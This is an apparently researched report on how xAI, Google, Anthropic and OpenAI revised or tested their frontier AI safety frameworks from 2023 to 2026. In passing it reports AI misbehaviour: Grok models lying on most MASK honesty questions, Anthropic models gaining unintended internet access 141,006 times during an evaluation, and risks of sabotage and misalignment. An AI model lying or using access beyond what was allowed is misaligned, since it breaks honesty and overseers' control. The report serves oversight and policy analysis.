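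The same card conflicts with another part of the August policy, in which xAI said it used the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) to tell its models not to deceive. xAI reported that Grok 4 Fast's deployed system prompt had no explicit instruction of this kind. When xAI added one in testing, the rate fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the version without reasoning would still have been over the limit.

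In November, xAI released Grok 4.1 in two versions. Gallagher writes that the Thinking version had an "honesty rate" of 49%, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 49% as the dishonesty rate, so the model narrowly met the 50% limit. Treating the 1,000 questions as a random sample gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 49% reliably from 50%.

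| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under 50%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
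| Grok 4.20, several agents | April 2026 | None reported | Unknown |

Both versions of Grok 4.1 were somewhat more dishonest than the earlier Grok 4, which had a dishonesty rate of 43%, although xAI wrote that training for honesty had reduced lying.

The limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions is harder to check. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3% of restricted biology prompts, which is under 1 in 20. When testers added an attack designed to trick the filter, it missed 20%. The policy doesn't specify whether the limit covers users who are trying to get round the safeguards, so it's unclear whether the second figure matters. The model may also refuse prompts that the filter misses, so the share it answers could be lower.

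### What xAI's policy requires now

xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with the California law. Both numerical limits survived, as did the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark. The change in legal setting mattered more than the changes in the text, since the state could now enforce the framework.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the first Grok card available under the new law, reports that the dishonesty rate fell to 27%, though xAI had modified the test. It gives no figure for the version in which several agents work together, because the test requires changes to the system prompt that interfere with the agents' instructions. That is a reasonable technical difficulty, but it meant that xAI deployed this version without a published score on the only honesty test in its framework.

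The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer includes either limit. xAI now promises to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety. It also promises to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. The framework still refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

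The new policy sets a condition for continuing development, which Seoul required and METR had not found in the old policy. It is much weaker on Seoul's requirement that people be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that lied on 71.9% of MASK questions could pass if xAI judged the overall risk acceptable, and nobody outside the company could show that this broke the policy. In the first section's terms, xAI changed its commitment, and the replacement is close to untestable. The new framework's sections on thresholds and acceptable risk don't explain why xAI removed the numbers, although the Seoul text calls for reasons when a company changes its approach.

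Dropping the MASK limit may have done little harm to safety. The critic who accused xAI of breaking it also argued, in the newsletter version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that the test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. But outsiders could catch xAI breaking its policy only because it set a numerical limit.

### Google's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro card

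Google's Frontier Safety Framework is built around capability thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels". A model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

In the version it published just before the Paris summit, Google added a large reservation, that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google reasoned that some safeguards do little good if only one company uses them, since a person who can't get help from one model will turn to another. This is a fair point about the value of acting alone, but Google had set no such condition in Seoul, where each company promised to hold back its own model whatever its rivals did.

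The first dispute over a particular Gemini model was about when Google published its model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish a model card until 16 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

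The Seoul commitments require a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but they set no date for the report. Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card therefore doesn't prove a breach, and it doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. Google is better described as having read the commitments narrowly, because it treated an experimental release as less than a full one. The public could use the model either way, and if a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, it can decide for itself how long the public waits.

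### The Deep Think update

The second dispute was about whether Google needed to evaluate a model again after updating it. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

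A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% looks material on any ordinary reading. Part of the rise may come from comparing a special mode for hard problems with the standard model. A gain on reasoning puzzles also doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous. But the clause, as Gallagher quotes it, applies to performance in general, and a new evaluation is meant to find out whether the danger has grown too.

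The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

The two answers are compatible if Google thought the old evaluations were enough and ran more as a precaution, but they are different defenses. If the old evaluations covered the update, Google had no duty to run new ones. Even if the clause did require new ones, Google complied if it ran suitable ones before the launch. Outsiders can't check this second defense without seeing the results.

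A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model, and that people therefore appear to have used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the old model's evaluation. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer misinformed people who were checking its promise, which would be more serious than a dispute over the word "material".

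"Read narrowly" applies here too, at least on the public evidence. To show that Google broke the promise, a critic would need to show that it ran no adequate evaluation before 12 February, because the quoted clause requires an evaluation but not its publication. The Seoul commitments did call for public transparency about how companies carry them out, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. A short note on 12 February saying which model Google had tested, and when, would have settled most of the argument and revealed very little.

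### Later revisions

By December 2025, Google's framework had reached version 3.0. METR lists five areas of risk in it: weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Most of the other frameworks covered fewer areas. OpenAI's tracked three and Meta's two.

Covering more risks doesn't make a company's promise to stop any firmer. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index thought Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Seven months earlier, those four, Microsoft and G42 were the six companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

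## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, when no other AI company had a safety framework. By GovAI's count, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Anthropic has issued eight more versions of the RSP. Early versions of the policy contained the industry's best-known promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew in February 2026.

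### How version 1.0 worked

Anthropic sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models with more dangerous abilities, such as giving someone real help in making a biological weapon, and called for stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic described both levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better idea of what such models could do.

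To get early warning of a dangerous model, Anthropic committed to running a full set of tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so a better algorithm counts like extra hardware. The tests also had to include a buffer, so that they would trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

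Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more dangerous models before it had the safeguards for them. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this commitment, which was central to the policy, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

A footnote allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. Ordinary competition from OpenAI or Google fell far short of that threshold.

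Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, greatly widened the exception, which in version 1.0 had required a rival that was close to malicious. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

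### The lapses of 2024

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reported four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0 in the first year.

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
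- In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, which is believable for a delay of three days. The third lapse could matter more, because a test that doesn't draw out what a model can do may miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models' abilities. Outsiders could hardly have found most of these lapses, so the company deserves some credit for listing them.

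But Version 2.0 also loosened two of the broken rules. It extended the three-month limit to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results. Anthropic said that rushed deadlines had produced worse evaluations, and that nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and had to track its own compliance better.

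Version 2.0 also relaxed the rules on autonomy. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 required only more testing and faster preparation for such a model, because Anthropic had decided that the level of autonomy it originally chose wasn't dangerous enough to require them.

### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

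Anthropic made two small revisions in spring 2025, before it first used ASL-3. In version 2.1, on 31 March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Anthropic could then reach ASL-3 before deciding how it would recognise a model that needed stronger safeguards.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded from its scope "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a capable foreign government. A new footnote extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders, and to sophisticated insiders generally. Anthropic activated the standard later that month.

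Anthropic defended this revision by arguing that the weapons risk at ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any question, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a stolen model can also spread to many people. The timing is harder to defend, because a standard is supposed to set what a company must finish before it goes ahead, and Anthropic narrowed this one within weeks of having to meet it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic would have failed to meet the older wording, so the revision counts as a change rather than a breach.

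### The rewrite of February 2026

Another threshold in Anthropic's policy required extra work once a model could do the job of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this level, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than the company liked. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

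Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. It rewrote the whole policy and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the industry should do. The table compares the earlier wording, mostly as GovAI reports it, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels" | A list of recommendations for the industry, of which Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
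| Security of model weights | ASL-3 security now, and an "ASL-4 security standard" against theft by states for more capable models | Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" ASL-3, while security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is a recommendation for the industry |
| AI research: threshold | A model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", with a second threshold for dramatic acceleration | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
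| AI research: duty | An "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model | Work towards published goals, while a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation for the industry |

RAND SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but gave up the obligation to have stronger ones in place before building more dangerous models. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

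Version 3.0 keeps some conditional duties to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. Both conditions are hard for one company to establish, and the first duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

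The list of risks changed as well. Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from it, and GovAI found no explanation in the new policy.

### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main argument was that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

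Anthropic also wrote that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without help, and gave RAND's top security level, SL5, as its example. RAND itself calls SL5 "currently not possible", which is a good reason not to promise it. But the difficulty of SL5 has little bearing on SL4, which Anthropic moved into its recommendations for the industry.

Another argument was that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic to declare its models safe. Admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could delay the company by months, and the tests were vague enough to leave the answer partly to judgement. GovAI notes that this gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it. The announcement of 10 February shows how uncomfortable the position had become, even if Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6.

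Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued more broadly against binding promises. By Mowshowitz's account, he argued that a company doesn't know enough to choose them well years in advance and may bind itself to something that does no good. He wrote that things might be different if there were strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power, but he feared that "overreaching" would have serious downsides. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the problem as a forecasting error, saying the company had expected better conditions for regulation and cooperation by 2026.

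GovAI thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the last, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

### Objections to the rewrite

GovAI still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny, and perhaps action from regulators. A report in which the company admits to high risk and explains why it is going ahead anyway will draw less attention. An actual pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic meant its warnings, and so might have helped with the collective action problem that the company gives as its reason for not pausing.

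By the same logic, Anthropic should advocate strongly for regulation, and in March 2026 GovAI thought the company was doing less than its argument called for. GovAI also suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain level.

Mowshowitz agreed that an unworkable promise was better withdrawn than quietly broken, but he objected that Anthropic could now use competition to excuse almost any risk. Version 2.0 let the company relax its safeguards once a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, while version 3.0 allows it to be the first to pass one. He also doubted that public goals would push staff to finish difficult safeguards as effectively as the prospect of having to stop.

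Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a threshold that forces a halt, danger can rise a little with each model, and there may be no particular moment when everyone notices.

### Whether the pause was a firm promise

Version 1.0 used the word "commit" about pausing and made an exception only for an emergency. Anthropic could not ignore this promise while it was in force, but it could replace the promise because the policy allowed the company to make amendments.

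Some employees described the policy as stronger than that. When a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it wanted to abandon them. He said some had told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers.

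Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought critics had taken Hubinger's remark out of context but agreed with much of the wider complaint. He wrote that the early text and many staff statements had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, that this reflected poor judgement, and that he was among those at fault.

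Thomas also disclosed that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. People at Anthropic were therefore discussing replacing the policy's central promise for more than a year while the public saw only the existing policy. Companies do need to draft in private, and Thomas doesn't describe a point at which anyone had decided to make the change. Still, anyone who joined Anthropic in 2025 because of the pause commitment would have had good reason to want to know about these discussions.

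"Changed" is the right label because Anthropic replaced the wording openly, and nobody has shown that it had trained or released a model in circumstances that called for a pause. Nor did it rely on the exception in version 2.0, since by its own account no rival had yet created the situation it feared. The critics' stronger argument is that Anthropic benefited from the policy before changing it. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped Anthropic recruit people who cared about safety, though he thought earlier talk of not pushing the frontier had helped more.

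### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, it must describe the threats, evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also admit when a risk is high in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small compared with that of other companies' models.

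The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what other companies' models already make possible, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic now grades itself on the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which have target dates. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. By April it had also launched several research projects on unusually strong security. This is a decent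 start, although launching the security projects is much easier than making them succeed.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was franker than critics had expected. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the exercise, because Anthropic disclosed many alarming things it could have kept to itself. One was an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released. Another was that its models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation. Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

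The report also revealed a gap in the ASL-3 protections, the main safeguards that Anthropic had promised to keep regardless of what its rivals did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the company had left its filters off on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed undetected, and it retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

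Whether this broke the policy depends on whether Anthropic had vetted these contractors and chosen to exempt them. In version 3.0, it promised to maintain protections that include filters, with exemptions for trusted users, so it could claim to have complied if it had exempted them. A deliberate exemption is hard to believe, because the February report did not cover the platforms as a source of risk.

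### The Trust and outside reviewers

Version 3.0 required outside review of a report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model (one past the AI research threshold) and left out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewers. The Trust had not used that power when the August report came out.

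Anthropic tried out outside reviews before it had to. METR (2026) examined the part of the February report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. It agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably without automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating from the report alone, but later evidence about the model persuaded it.

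The terms of these reviews have varied. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. The policy's formal process gives the company no veto. Reviewers must keep certain information confidential but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic.

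Anthropic updated version 3.0 four times between April and July. Besides giving the Trust new powers, the updates narrowed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. Version 3.4, of 8 July, also reduced the number of employees guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read them. Now Anthropic must give access to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. This protects secrets, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version is misleading.

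### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic revised the threshold for AI research the most. Version 3.0 referred to two years of progress in one, which could mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the pace of progress. In version 3.1, dated 2 April, Anthropic chose the second meaning. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

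In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which multiplies effective scale by 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grew only threefold that year, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years' worth of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

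Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice its earlier pace, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The earlier pace is the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

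The July revision also excluded a disputed case. If a chip shortage would have held a year's growth to a factor of 3, and AI tools brought it back up to 9, AI would have doubled the pace. But the pace would only be normal, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might well continue without speeding up, and it wants to detect the start of a runaway process. The drawback is that AI could be doing a large part of the research without meeting the threshold.

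Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. According to Mowshowitz, the August report describes the real danger as a year in which effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. The report concluded that the company hadn't yet reached the warning level. Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of finding the causes of past technical problems at Anthropic. The company thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

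### Crossing the threshold

METR doubted that conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had unusually good evidence, because Anthropic had let it interview staff and see internal data on training, use of computing power and unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

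Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before, Anthropic had written, while expressing uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic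 expects as well as one it has observed.

When Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must carry out its planned work on security, internal monitoring and alignment testing, and an outside reviewer must examine its reports, but it does not have to stop. The old policy would have required far more. According to GovAI, Anthropic had used nearly the same measure, two years of progress in one, for its higher AI research threshold, and a model that reached it would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. Mowshowitz noted in his review of the August report that security for the weights was still at ASL-3. So within nine months of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic was close to the situation the promise was meant to cover.

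This supports both sides of the February argument. Karnofsky and his colleagues had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about a threshold if it didn't then have to stop, and Anthropic did announce this one before any single model had clearly crossed it. Critics had predicted that a threshold without a pause would change little, and Anthropic went ahead with its share listing nine days later.

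The remaining duty to delay when Anthropic is in the lead probably won't apply either. It applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The training delay of November 2026

After the February rewrite, some critics dismissed voluntary promises altogether. In the reactions Mowshowitz collected, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that, as far as he could recall, the companies had almost always backed out of expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". Garrison Lovely, a journalist, called self-regulation a farce and expected every company to disappoint.

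On 30 November, Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that leading the field lets Anthropic set an example that others follow, but admitted that it also risks speeding the field up. He still thought a general pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted the industry to slow down. He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone.

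The largest was the delay of at least six weeks, which moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, so each model will start helping to build the next one slightly later.

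Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" given how close the competition is. The delay may be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but it doesn't bind other companies. The shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors didn't mind, though the price may have moved for other reasons.

In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant disadvantage to itself. Six weeks is a weak test of his prediction that it wouldn't, but it is more than the pause commitment had produced in over two years.

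The policy did not require the delay. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated that it may consider pausing even when its commitments do not require it, and version 3.4 adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current. Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time, but for now the company can end the delay or the 14-day wait without amending its policy.

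## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 July 2023, two weeks before the first White House pledges, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, to be used over four years.

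### The 20% computing pledge

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's share of computing power never came close to 20%. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

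In 2023, OpenAI promised the computing power for research on aligning superhuman AI. The August statement instead describes it as being for "safety efforts", which could include filters for ChatGPT. Altman also gave no figure for what the Superalignment team had received.

Outsiders had almost no way to test the pledge, even though it included a number. They would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023, and whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received. They would also have needed a delivery schedule. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, it had to give the work 20 units by July 2027, but it could supply 5 a year or leave nearly all of them to the last year. The fact that the team had received very little after ten months therefore did not prove a breach, though dissolving the team made it hard to see how OpenAI would deliver the rest.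 Fortune's sources knew far more than the public, but they were anonymous.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework five months after the computing pledge, and named Superalignment among the teams that would help propose safeguards. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and was in force during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

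| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Builds working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
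| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research at a superhuman level, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's example of the last threshold is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. By comparison, Anthropic's early warning for automated research comes when the pace of progress doubles.

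OpenAI runs automated tests on each new frontier model and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is rated High in any category, staff also write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protection works. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports before making its recommendation. The group's independence is limited, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse a decision.

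A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying safeguards is easier than building them, but elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues.

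### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), required OpenAI to rate a model from low to critical in each risk category, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release the model only if every score with safeguards was medium or below.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
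| Condition for release | A score of medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or below with safeguards | No Critical ability without adequate safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations, at intervals that OpenAI sets | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
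| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Given lower priority |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |

OpenAI dropped the second score because it thought repeating the ability tests was the wrong way to judge safeguards. That is reasonable, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer it after a jailbreak. But the change replaced a fixed ceiling with a judgement about whether the remaining risk was small enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for that judgement. An early forum review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the document was less of a commitment because its sections on safeguards did not state how sure OpenAI had to be.

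The removal of persuasion from the framework attracted the most attention, including from Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules already banned political manipulation. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. The old Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argued that such a model could do enormous political damage without causing the deaths or financial losses by which OpenAI now measured harm.

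Some changes made the framework stricter. Under the 2023 wording, a model that found unknown flaws reached the Critical level only if it could do so "across all software projects", which perhaps no model ever would. Under the 2025 wording, it must be able to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI also added protections against a misaligned model used inside the company, and the forum review welcomed them.

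The clause on rivals applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. Anthropic's 2024 exception had a similar purpose, but OpenAI's clause sets a minimum by tying its safeguards to the rival's. That minimum is very low if the rival has almost no safeguards.

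Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not have to announce anything when that risk changes the decision.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. Altman called it the first to hit "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three warning tests, and so treated it as High.

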